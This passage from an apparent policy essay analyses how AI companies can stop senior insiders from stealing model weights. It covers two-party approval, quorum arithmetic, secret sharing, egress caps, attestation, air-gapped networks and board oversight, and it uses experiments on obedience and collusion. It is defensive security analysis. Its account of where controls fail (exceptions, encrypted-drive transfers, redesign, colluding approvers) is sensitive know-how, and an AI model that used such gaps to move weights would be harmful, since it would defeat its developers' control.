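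Pho's sentence is harder to reconcile with this. He said he took the material home to work on it, which resembles Deutch's conduct, but he went to prison. He took an enormous quantity, and officials believed that the NSA had to abandon important work as a result, so harm may explain much of the difference in punishment. But Berger destroyed documents, and both he and Petraeus lied when officials questioned them. Courts and prosecutors normally consider an offence more serious when it involves such behaviour, yet neither man faced a separate charge for it.

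A few famous cases are not enough to show how much rank affects sentencing. Agencies handle many junior employees' mistakes with reprimands that never reach a court or a newspaper, so the public record probably makes the treatment of staff look harsher than it is. There is better evidence that rank affects what happens before a case reaches a prosecutor. Archives employees hesitated to confront Berger because of who he was, and Deutch's former subordinates let him keep his clearances even though they knew what was on his computers. Hanssen's and Teixeira's superiors were also lenient, but they did not know they were dealing with a spy or a leaker.

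Some senior officials can also change whether a disclosure is an offence. The executive order on classified information lets the president and certain officials declassify material within their authority. Deutch and Petraeus had this power in office but did not claim to have used it on the files in question, and Berger no longer held office when he removed the documents. Hegseth did rely on his authority, and the inspector general accepted that he was entitled to decide whether the strike details were classified. An airman who sent the same message could not have used that defence. A complete log would have shown what Hegseth sent and to whom, but whether he had disclosed a secret depended on his own decision.

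## Requiring a second person's approval

Hegseth could decide on his own whether his message was secret. Under multi-party authorization, no one can make that kind of decision alone, so a senior insider has to involve at least one other person while there is still time to stop the plan. How much this helps depends largely on who that person is and what happens to them if they refuse.

### From request to expiry

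Anthropic tightened the security around its model weights in May 2025, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model. One measure was a form of multi-party authorization the company calls two-party control. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to model weights must prove their identity with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

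Suppose an engineer needs to move a weights file because a storage machine is failing. The physical key makes it hard for someone who has stolen only the engineer's password to pose as the engineer. The approver can check the stated reason, since a failing machine should have produced a fault report. Investigators can later compare that reason with what the engineer did.

The approver has to agree at the time of each request. Otherwise an engineer who received permission for one project could still use it two years later, when the project had ended and nobody remembered why the permission existed.

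Ending permissions after each job reduces the time during which an account is worth attacking. If an engineer needs access for four hours a month, the account can open the weights only about 0.5% of the time, so an intruder who takes it over will usually have no access to them. Anthropic similarly argues that two-party control makes the takeover of any one account less likely to expose the weights and leaves less activity to monitor. But an engineer who copies the weights during the permitted four hours still has the copy afterwards.

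These benefits are clearest against outsiders. Anthropic's standard defines a "sophisticated insider" as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard is not meant to stop the risk from these people, who include everyone who can legitimately use two-party control. The control still applies to them and may well stop some, but Anthropic does not claim that it is sufficient. Anthropic's announcement lists two-party authorization as one of more than 100 security controls, and Anthropic says it will keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

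Anthropic's description does not specify who may act as the second person, including whether an executive could use a subordinate. The company also said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Exceptions are normal in a new system, but an exception to two-party control lets someone reach the weights without a second person's approval. The power to grant exceptions therefore needs as much protection as the power to approve requests.

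Changes to the software that runs the approvals need a second person's approval, because anyone who could edit it alone could remove the rule and then act without an approver. Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, and it gives designated teams responsibility for critical parts of the code.

### How many approvers, out of how many

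A larger pool of approvers lets urgent work continue when someone is away, but gives a dishonest requester more people to try. The table shows this trade-off for hypothetical pools in which each approver would approve 10% of bad requests and be unreachable in 20% of emergencies. In these pools, approvers decide independently and the requester may ask all of them.

| Quorum | Bad requests that pass | Urgent requests that find enough approvers |
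|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 80% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 64% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 99.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 94.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

To get the 0.9% for a quorum of 3 of 5, add the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five approvers wrongly agree:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

Requiring approval from three of five key holders is slightly better at stopping bad requests than requiring it from both of two, and far better in an emergency when a key holder can't be reached. But a company that moves from two of two to two of five for convenience lets through about eight times as many bad requests.

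Some organisations let one person act alone in an emergency and have the decision reviewed afterwards. During the emergency, this replaces a preventive control with a detective one, so it matters a great deal who can declare an emergency.

### Splitting a secret among key holders

An approval rule in software works only while the software runs as intended. Cryptography can enforce a quorum without relying on a program to count the approvals. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret, such as a file's decryption key, among n people so that any k of them can reconstruct it together, but fewer than k learn nothing about it.

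When k is 2, the method uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line

y = 7 + 3x.

This line crosses the vertical axis at 7. Each holder receives one point on it: the first gets (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Only one straight line passes through any two of these points, so any two holders can draw it and read off the 7. A holder with a single point can draw lines through it that cross the axis anywhere, and can't tell which is right. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, as a clock does at 12, because with ordinary numbers a single point could make some secrets more likely than others.

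When k is 3, the scheme uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. The general formula is

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹,

where s is the secret and the other coefficients are random. A new holder can join at any time by receiving another point on the same curve.

Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally and requires three executives to sign each one. He noted that the scheme could also reflect rank. Suppose a signature takes three points, and each ordinary executive holds one, each vice-president two and the president three. Three executives can then sign a cheque together, as can a vice-president with one other executive, and the president can sign alone. The scheme enforces whatever distribution the company chooses, even if it lets the president sign without anyone else's approval.

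When enough holders in a secret-sharing scheme combine their points, the complete key exists on some machine, and anyone who controls that machine can keep it. Unlike a timed permission, the key does not expire. Hardware that enforces the quorum and never releases the key can avoid this problem. Secret sharing also cannot stop a chief executive from telling three employees to hand over their points.

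### When rank sways both approvers

The 1% for a quorum of 2 of 2 comes from multiplying 0.1 by 0.1, which is correct only if one approver's mistake makes the other's no more likely. When the request comes from a senior insider, both approvers may give way for the same reason. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the requester's rank sways both of them, and that they otherwise decide independently. The share of bad requests that pass is then

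0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208,

or about 21%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how quickly a shared weakness can dominate the result. Adding a third approver, whom rank would sway as well, brings the figure down only to 20.1%. Cutting the chance of such pressure from 20% to 2% brings it down to about 3%, even with just two approvers. Heartland's approvers, who all worked for the chief executive, had a shared weakness of this kind.

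### Nurses who received a wrong order

Hospital experiments give some idea of how strong the effect of rank can be. Like an approver reviewing a senior insider's request, a nurse can refuse a doctor's order but has less authority than the doctor. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the best-known study and compares it with later ones.

In Charles Hofling's study, a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses who had never met him and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. The maximum daily dose on the label was 10 mg, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules barred nurses from giving medication on a telephoned order. Dr Smith said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

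Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, which was in fact a harmless placebo, before a hidden observer stopped them. Deference explains only part of this result. About half of the 21 had not noticed the overdose, while the rest had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe.

The nurses also told the researchers that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. People broke the rule so often that a telephoned order no longer seemed like a warning sign. A missing reason could easily stop seeming like one too at a company where executives often skip giving a reason.

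Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 of them said they would refuse. These were different people at a different hospital, and most were students, so the comparison is loose, but it is still a good reason not to rely on approvers' assurances that they would stand up to the boss.

Later results vary widely. In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with an order for an overdose, and only 2 prepared to give it. Unlike in Hofling's experiment, the caller used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, the drug was a familiar one (Valium), and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. Because all three conditions differed, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. A familiar doctor's name should, if anything, have made the order easier to trust, which suggests that knowing the drug or talking to colleagues helped more.

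However, colleagues in the room do not always stop a senior person's mistake. *Errors During Resuscitation* (Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated emergency in which 48 hospital teams treated an infant with a dangerously fast heartbeat. Partway through, an actor playing a senior physician came in and gave an incorrect order. According to Simply Psychology, exactly half the teams followed it. Teams were more likely to follow the order when the actor behaved more hierarchically and when team members were poor at challenging one another. In another simulation, 21 of 59 students of respiratory therapy and paramedicine did not directly challenge a senior doctor who repeatedly failed to insert a breathing tube.

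In the three studies where someone gave a wrong order, the share of people who went along with it ranged from 11% to 95%. No single figure for the effect of rank would fit all three, but the 20% in the earlier calculation does not look pessimistic. Dr Smith had no power over the nurses' careers beyond what his title implied, whereas a chief executive can dismiss an approver.

### When both people gain

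The nurses had nothing to gain from giving an overdose. If both people profit from breaking a rule, adding a second person can make matters worse. Weisel and Shalvi (2015) tested this with dice in *The collaborative roots of corruption*. One player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The other player saw that number, then also rolled in private and reported one. If the reports matched, each player received that many euros, and otherwise neither received any. Each pair played 20 rounds.

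Honest pairs would have reported about 3.3 matches on average, but the 20 pairs in the experiment reported 16.3. People who played both roles alone also lied, but less, reporting 11.0. Half of the second players reported a match in every round, including all five whose partners reported a six every time but only five of the other 15. Weisel and Shalvi suggest that people treat a partner's obvious lying as an invitation to lie themselves.

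The researchers also tried paying the second player one euro per round, whatever the dice showed. The amount the experimenters overpaid because of lying fell by 78%. Reported matches fell to 8.3, which was still more than twice as many as honest players would have reported, so some people will lie for a partner's benefit alone.

This experiment provides little evidence about how well a formal approval rule works, because nobody in it had the job of checking and no record could expose a liar. It does suggest that approvers should not share in the gains from what they approve. For example, an approver whose bonus depends on releasing a model by a certain date is a poor judge of a request to skip a safety test to meet that date.

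Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested joint approval more directly. The four-eyes principle requires at least two people to take part in a decision, and anti-corruption bodies often recommend it. In a game with 192 participants, a briber could offer an official up to 12 units of money, and the official received three times the amount sent. The official could reject the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and pay 4 units to do the briber a favour. The favour earned the briber 16 units and cost the public, represented by other participants or a charity, 24 units. The same people played together for ten rounds.

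When a single official decided, 25% of the possible corrupt deals succeeded. In other groups, two officials had to agree. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the game imposed the honest choice, so either official could veto a deal. With two officials, 47% of deals succeeded when each received the full bribe and 42% when they had to share it. If each had been as corruptible as an official acting alone and had decided independently, only about 6% would have succeeded.

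Schikora suggests that pairs were better at working out how to earn more over ten rounds. An official who takes a bribe and does nothing saves 4 units now but may get smaller bribes later. Some deals with a single official may therefore have failed because the official cheated the briber, not because the official was honest. This makes the experiment less relevant to a company's approvers, who seldom negotiate a series of bribes with the same requester. But the experiment still shows that a right of veto can offer little protection when the people who hold it would rather agree.

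Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the two-person rule to the people offering the bribe instead. They found no effect when participants played once, but the rule reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The two bribers could not talk to each other, as Horten (2018) points out in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, and this difference from Schikora's experiment may explain the better result.

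Horten tested this explanation in a student seminar paper with 177 participants. Two officials each decided whether to accept a bribe, and the deal went ahead only if both did. When they could not communicate, each official accepted about 50% of the bribes, and both accepted in 25% of cases, the rate expected from independent decisions. When they could chat for 30 seconds beforehand, each accepted 52%, but both accepted in 41% of cases, compared with the 27% expected from independent decisions.

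The chat hardly changed how corrupt the officials were. It mostly made them agree more often, and the share of bribes they both rejected rose from 25% to 38%. But a two-person rule relies on one person objecting when the other does not, and such cases fell from half of all bribes to about a fifth. Horten gave participants snacks instead of money, so the result is weak evidence on its own, but it clearly shows how two approvers can lose their independence without either becoming less honest.

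Nurses in the hospital studies resisted better when they could consult their colleagues, but those colleagues had no stake in the overdose, whereas both officials in the bribery games would have profited from a deal. A sensible rule would let approvers seek advice from people who gain nothing from the request, but have each approver record a decision before discussing it with the other.

### Choosing approvers and showing them the request

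This suggests that approvers should come from outside the requester's reporting line. For an engineer's request, a company can easily use someone from another department. But every employee is in the chief executive's reporting line, so the chief executive's requests need an approver whom the chief executive can't dismiss.

Nor should the person making a request be able to choose who approves it. Suppose that a company has 50 qualified approvers and that each would independently agree to a certain bad request 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of them would agree is

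1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

If each of 50 possible approvers independently has a 5% chance of agreeing to an improper request, there is about a 92% chance that at least one would agree. A requester who knows colleagues well enough to find that person will therefore succeed about 92% of the time, compared with 5% if the system assigns an approver at random. Requiring two approvers reduces the chance of success to 0.25% if the system assigns both at random, but only to 72% if the requester can choose both. These figures are illustrative. In practice, a requester may not know whom to ask, and one who approaches the wrong colleague risks being reported to security.

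Assigning approvers at random fails if the requester can resubmit a refused request until it reaches a more agreeable approver. The system should therefore record each refusal and show it to anyone who considers the request later. It might also send repeated requests to the security team.

Approvers must also be able to see what they are approving. Half of Hofling's obedient nurses did not notice the dose, although it was on the label. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after its authorised signers approved a transaction whose real contents they could not see. For a request to copy model weights, the approver needs to know which files will move, where they will go and how long the permission will last. This information should come from a system the requester does not control, because the requester's description may be false.

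The second person needs to know what they are approving and have enough time to review it. The NSA's rule that two people must be present in its machine rooms, for instance, would not by itself ensure that one knew what the other was typing. An approver who handles 100 requests in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each and may approve them by habit.

These rules can conflict. The people best able to judge a technical request often work closely with the person who made it, and someone from another department may not understand what the files are for. An AI company may have only a few employees who can tell whether a particular experiment needs a full copy of the weights, which makes it hard to assign approvers at random. A company can instead require two approvals for different reasons. A technical colleague confirms that the request makes sense, and someone whom the requester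 can't reward or punish confirms that the company should allow it. This makes collusion harder but slows down routine work, so a company would have to reserve it for the most sensitive requests.

Approvers need protection when they refuse. In the calculations above, an approver's chance of wrongly agreeing is fixed, but in reality it depends on the consequences of refusing. If a refusal leads to an angry call and a bad performance review, the approver will soon learn to say yes. A company could have someone other than the requester's managers decide on approvers' pay and promotion, and could treat a certain number of refusals as a sign that the control works.

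### Nuclear launch

The control of US nuclear weapons is an extreme example of an approval system that covers everyone except the person at the top. Two officers in an underground control centre operate each group of land-based missiles. To launch, they have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew at another site has to give the same command. The crews also need codes that arrive with the order, so they can't launch without one even if they all agree.

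The president, by contrast, can order a launch alone. The Secretary of Defense and military commanders may advise against it, but the president does not need their consent or that of Congress. Before passing on the order, officers check a code that the president carries to confirm that the order comes from the president, but they do not assess whether it is wise. Further down the chain of command, the two-person rule prevents a single officer from launching without authority, but both officers are likewise expected to carry out a valid order.

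The main argument for letting the president order a nuclear launch alone is speed. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, which might leave the president less than ten to decide. If a second official had to agree and could not be reached, an enemy might hope to destroy American missiles before anyone could launch them. Sole authority also keeps the decision with an elected civilian rather than a general. Neither reason applies as strongly to using nuclear weapons first, when there may be days to deliberate. In 2016 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed a law that would have prevented a president from launching first unless Congress had declared war and authorised the strike.

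People in the chain of command can still refuse. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that the military does not have to follow an illegal order. When a senator asked what would happen if a commander said he was not ready to proceed, Kehler said he did not know exactly. Refusal depends on an individual's judgement and courage, and that person often has little time to think.

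The military also trains and selects crews to carry out orders reliably. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. It had a real concern, since a deterrent is less credible if crews may decline to fire. But its response must also have discouraged others from asking.

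AI companies can't easily use the same argument about speed to exempt a chief executive. They may need to cut off an intruder within minutes, but they can let any authorised employee do that without letting anyone copy the weights alone. Copying or moving the weights will rarely be too urgent to wait for three of five approvers to answer.

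## Limits enforced by hardware

Staff may waive a rule when a chief executive insists, but a network link built to carry one megabit per second still carries no more than that. A hardware limit stays in force until someone reconfigures, replaces or bypasses the equipment, and a chief executive usually needs time and other people's skills to do that.

Some built-in limits are much easier to change than others. Heartland's wire system had a daily limit, yet several of Hanes's transfers exceeded it. If an administrator can raise a cap from a settings page, a senior insider can order the administrator to raise it. Egress limits, hardware security modules, confidential computing and isolated networks can put firmer limits on what insiders do with model weights. These mechanisms differ at least as much in who can change them as in what they block.

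### Egress limits

Model weights are very large files, unlike most secrets. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued that their size could help the defender. A company might cap the data leaving its servers so tightly that even someone with full control of the servers could not get the weights out, while customers still received their answers.

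A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the link gives the shortest time in which anyone could send the model out.

| Cap on outgoing data | Shortest time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

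The cap can't be lower than the traffic the company has to send its customers. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a post about research on this problem, estimates that OpenAI produces roughly 1 terabyte of text a day. That averages 93 megabits per second, and a cap just high enough to allow that traffic would also allow someone to copy out a 2-terabyte model in two days. The estimate is rough, and one reader of the post thought 1 to 10 terabytes a day for each data centre was more likely.

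In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) propose compressing the text before it leaves and restoring it outside. Text is predictable, so it compresses much better than weights do. Using a language model tuned to the subject, they shrank real chatbot conversations to about 9% of their original size. At that ratio, 1 terabyte of text becomes 90 gigabytes, and under a daily cap of that size, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take about 22 days. They also tried a more extreme method. A weaker model outside the cap asks a stronger one inside it ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave. This corrected between 7% and 72% of the weaker model's errors, depending on the test, which is too unreliable for customers.

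A thief who used the whole link would cut off every customer, and someone would notice. Using only 5% of a link that carries 1 terabyte a day would attract less attention, but the theft would take 40 days. The cap therefore works best with monitoring.

At one megabit per second, the theft would take 185 days, long enough for an engineer to have second thoughts, tell a director or resign. But if every alarm goes to someone who takes instructions from the suspect, the copying will still finish.

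A cap set in a router's software restricts most staff, but not the network team or anyone who directs it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter cap. The draft, from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from leading AI companies, describes defences against the most capable states. Model weights would stay inside small protected networks called weight enclaves. Hardware at the boundary would limit outgoing data to a rate too slow to move a model out in any useful time, even if nobody noticed the attempt. The draft assumes that models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and calls for other controls where they are not.

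The draft lets staff carry larger transfers out of an enclave on encrypted drives. A company needs an exception like this to send a model to a second data centre. But a senior insider who wants the weights would ask for a drive instead of a faster link, so the protection would depend on who approves drives.

An egress limit only restricts data sent over the network, so physical security is also needed to stop people from carrying data out. A pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes, and copying that much at one gigabyte per second takes 33 minutes. Thiergart and colleagues want two authorised people present at all times in the rooms that hold the equipment, with interlocking doors at every entrance and no wireless devices inside. These precautions also make it harder to replace the device that enforces the limit.

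Anthropic announced preliminary egress limits in May 2025 and described them as more experimental than its other new controls. It expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal the model weights before being detected. Setting the limits had already made the company work out how data left its internal systems, which improved its monitoring.

### Keys that need several people

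If a company stores its weights only in encrypted form, a thief who copies the file cannot use it without the key. The company can keep that key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key internally without revealing it. The module can also require a quorum to approve every operation.

The internet's naming system uses such modules to protect its root key, which lets computers check that the records linking website names to network addresses are genuine. IANA, which manages the key, issues seven smart cards for each module, and activating the module takes three of them. Members of the internet community, not IANA staff, are responsible for the cards. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* describes who does what.

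The cards sit in safe deposit boxes that each take two physical keys to open. IANA keeps one key and an outsider keeps the other, according to *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021), an article from the internet registry APNIC. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that the modules never connect to a network and can destroy the root key if they detect tampering.

IANA's managers can't use the root key just by ordering their staff to, because the staff can't open the boxes properly without the outsiders. The outsiders can't use it alone either, because IANA controls the building and the other set of box keys. An AI company could copy this arrangement, but it would do little to restrain a chief executive who had appointed all seven card holders.

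The main drawback of requiring a quorum is the time it takes. IANA can gather people for a ceremony because it needs the root key only a few times a year, whereas an AI company's servers load weights every time they restart. Waiting for three people each time would be unworkable. The company could instead let the module release the key automatically to any server that proves it is running approved software, and require the quorum only for changes to the list of approved software.

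### Confidential computing and attestation

On an ordinary server, the weights sit unencrypted in memory while the model runs, and an administrator of that server could read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. It depends on attestation, a hardware proof of which code is running, which works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of each piece of software as it loads.
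3. The chip signs the hashes with its built-in key.
4. The system that guards the decryption key checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software.
5. If they match, that system sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected hardware can use.

Suppose an administrator adds a line of code to the software so that it copies the weights elsewhere. The hash changes, the comparison fails, and the server never receives the key. To get the key, the administrator needs whoever maintains the list of approved software to add the altered version.

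Thiergart and colleagues also want chips to reject firmware, the basic software inside the chip, unless the manufacturer has signed it. An AI company's executives would then be unable to alter this lowest layer of protection, though the manufacturer's executives still could.

According to Thiergart and colleagues, commercial chips still fell short of the draft's requirements as of March 2026. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, relied on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and commercial suppliers did not design their protections to withstand physical attacks. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protections on widely used processors. New security features take years to develop, so an AI company has to press its suppliers for them long before it needs them.

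### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation on a large scale to protect its customers' data from its own staff. Its Private Cloud Compute system, announced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. In most cloud services, administrators can log in to a live server during an outage, and Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* calls it exceptionally difficult to limit what they do there. Apple therefore left out remote login tools. The servers run only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can load more code while they are running.

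Apple also left out general-purpose logging, because a log might expose what customers had asked. Only measurements chosen in advance can leave a server. Apple gave up some detective controls to strengthen a preventive one. That makes sense for customers' private requests, but an AI company would have good reason to keep logging what its own employees ask an unreleased model.

A customer's phone sends nothing to a server until it has checked that the server's software matches an entry in a public, tamper-evident log. Apple promises to publish each version for inspection within 90 days of listing it. An outside observer also monitors the checks on new servers. *PCC* (2024), an assessment by the security firm Trail of Bits, found flaws in the design but judged it "far better than many other existing designs".

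In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). Apple does not own or operate this equipment (InfoQ, 2026), so the design also has to keep out Google's administrators. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation relies on at least two independent suppliers wherever a compromised part could leak customers' data. One dishonest supplier should therefore be unable to fake the proof alone. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

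Apple says it keeps "complete control" over the software, wherever the servers are. An Apple engineer can't read a customer's request, but Apple's leaders could in principle order a new version that recorded requests. Phones would accept that version if Apple's staff signed it and listed it in the public log. The log entry would remain, and researchers could find the change once Apple published the software, perhaps 90 days later. Against Apple's leaders, the system therefore relies partly on detection after the fact, though people outside Apple can do it.

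### Isolated networks and Anthropic's prototypes

An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to the outside. This blocks remote theft, even by routes the defenders have not thought of. But someone who can have a cable installed or approve a physical transfer can still get data out.

Isolation makes everyday work slower. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, programmers could not write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, because all code would need testing and signing first. A company also could not network enclaves at different sites directly, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres.

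Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes two projects that the company had chosen by April 2026. One was to simulate its main work on isolated networks at a very small scale, with a few limited remote connections and matching physical security, and to estimate the loss of productivity. The other was "provable inference", a method of signing a model's outputs so that the company could trace them to a particular set of weights. Anthropic had also considered studying whether confidential computing could cover all its research, but did not choose that project.

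On May 5, Anthropic postponed the first deadline for the isolation project from mid-May to the end of September, to free staff for broader security improvements. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

In an update on October 19, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test how much productivity would be lost, but it gave no figure. It had not focused on the matching physical controls. It had begun to put some of the necessary controls into production and planned to move systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

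This is progress, but it does not settle the doubt from May. Running a finished model in isolation is probably easier than doing research that way, since a server that answers requests needs fewer kinds of connection than a researcher does. A prototype without physical controls can show how much isolation slows people down, but not whether it would stop an insider who can enter the building.

The other project, which Anthropic now calls inference verification, produced a prototype that checks whether outputs in live traffic come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all text that passes between its internal systems, which exposed one rare, harmless error. Inference verification could reveal that someone had secretly swapped a model for an altered one. It would not help if a leader had the altered model registered as the official version.

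Inference verification can also strengthen an egress limit. A server that answers customers has to send data out, and a thief might hide stolen data in the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining verification with egress limits for this reason. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds a test that a company can repeat after every response while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. The test failed to detect some very slow leaks within 250 responses. Stealing a whole model that slowly might take too long to be worthwhile, but a thief could still send out a small secret.

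### Who can order a redesign

A chief executive who can approve new software, appoint the key holders or order a redesign can remove the limits that hardware imposes. If a company uses all four mechanisms, its chief executive can't copy the weights tonight, but could replace the key holders, have a new program approved that exports the weights, or build the next data centre without an egress limit.

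The draft by Thiergart and colleagues leaves much of this power inside the company. The chief security officer or a site security manager certifies that a facility meets the standard, and both normally answer to the chief executive. The draft lists the value of this self-certification as an open question.

Hardware still makes a leader's task harder, because changing it takes more people and more time. Suppose getting round an approval rule requires help from two employees, rebuilding a protected system requires help from twelve, and each employee independently has a 10% chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects rises from 19% to 72%. Real employees influence one another, and an electrician who installs a cable may not know what it is for. But rebuilding a system also leaves purchase orders and maintenance records, and it gives uneasy employees weeks rather than minutes to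 speak up.

### Outside key holders and enforced delays

A company can arrange its keys so that a redesign needs the consent of people it does not employ. Its own staff must hold fewer keys than the quorum requires, or they can act without the outsiders. The company will probably want the same limit on the outsiders. A quorum of 4 of 6, with three holders inside the company and three outside, meets both conditions and still works when any two holders are unreachable.

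The outsiders' consent has to cover changes to the system as well as use of the key. If the company keeps an unencrypted backup of the weights, or can set up the modules again with new key holders, the outside keys protect very little. The outsiders also need enough technical help to judge a request, and a contract that the chief executive can't end the first time they refuse one.

Enforced delays are a milder restriction. Banks have long fitted vaults with time locks that keep everyone, including the manager, out until a set hour. An AI company's equipment could similarly wait, say, fourteen days before applying any change that loosens a limit, and notify the outside key holders on the first day. Changes that tighten a limit could take effect immediately, so staff can still shut out an intruder.

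A chief executive with a good reason for a change would get it two weeks late, which is easier to accept than a veto. But the delay protects the weights only if someone who receives the notice can stop the change. The delay can also leave a serious flaw in approved software open for longer, because the repair may itself count as a change that has to wait, unless the outside key holders can approve it early.

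A bandwidth cap would not prevent private use of an unreleased model, because the answers are tiny compared with the weights. Even a link capped at one megabit per second can carry nearly 11 gigabytes a day, thousands of times more text than anyone could read. Attestation could help by letting the company release the decryption key only to software that sends a record of every request, including the chief executive's, to a log outside the company. The executive could still misuse the model, but would first have to get different software approved to avoid being recorded.

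### Know-how that fits into a conversation

These mechanisms suit model weights because weights are large and a company can keep them in a few known places, which it can't do with its research methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in July, examines how to protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

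A one-page description of a new training method might contain 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits. It would pass through a one-megabit link in 0.024 seconds, while the 2-terabyte model would take 185 days. Other insights are harder to steal, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong connection between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop thought that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, could have leaked in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

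A stolen insight is less immediately useful than stolen weights because the thief needs computing power, data and engineers to apply it. However, it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an adversary might obtain insights, and the experts they consulted worried most about people, including employees who reveal something by accident. Their main remedy is compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the fourth of their five security levels, encryption separates the compartments, and no single insider should be able to obtain a complete set of insights. At the fifth, nobody works across the most sensitive compartments, staff may discuss the work only at approved sites, and the company restricts their travel and may house them on the premises. The experts disagreed about whether such measures would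 be worth the disruption.

Compartments are hard to apply to executives, because somebody has to decide which projects to fund and which results to combine. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count executives among the people whose minds hold critical knowledge. A company could limit what a chief executive could give away by withholding technical details that person does not need. It could hardly do so with a chief executive who also leads the research, and no equipment can remove what such a person already knows.

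## Oversight from outside the chain of command

Only other people can restrain a chief executive who can redesign the equipment or already knows the research. Those people need to be independent, but a company can easily call someone independent who isn't. A useful test is whether the executive can dismiss the overseers, outvote them, withhold information from them or outlast them, for instance by waiting for their contract or support to run out.

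Outside oversight can fail if auditors have no access to records or if they can be dismissed before they report. The outside audits in Indonesia and Brazil restrained local leaders who had no power to dismiss the auditors. Even independent overseers are only a detective control if all they can do is report what they find.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. A non-profit board then controlled the company and had no duty to maximise investors' profits. Altman and the board's chair, Greg Brockman, held two of its six seats. The other four directors voted to remove Altman: the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Altman could not dismiss or outvote these four directors.

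The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no examples. Toner gave some in a podcast interview the following May. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever later testified in a lawsuit that he had sent the outside directors a long memo about Altman's conduct and had kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions. If these accounts are accurate, the directors had the authority to judge the chief executive but often depended on him for the facts.

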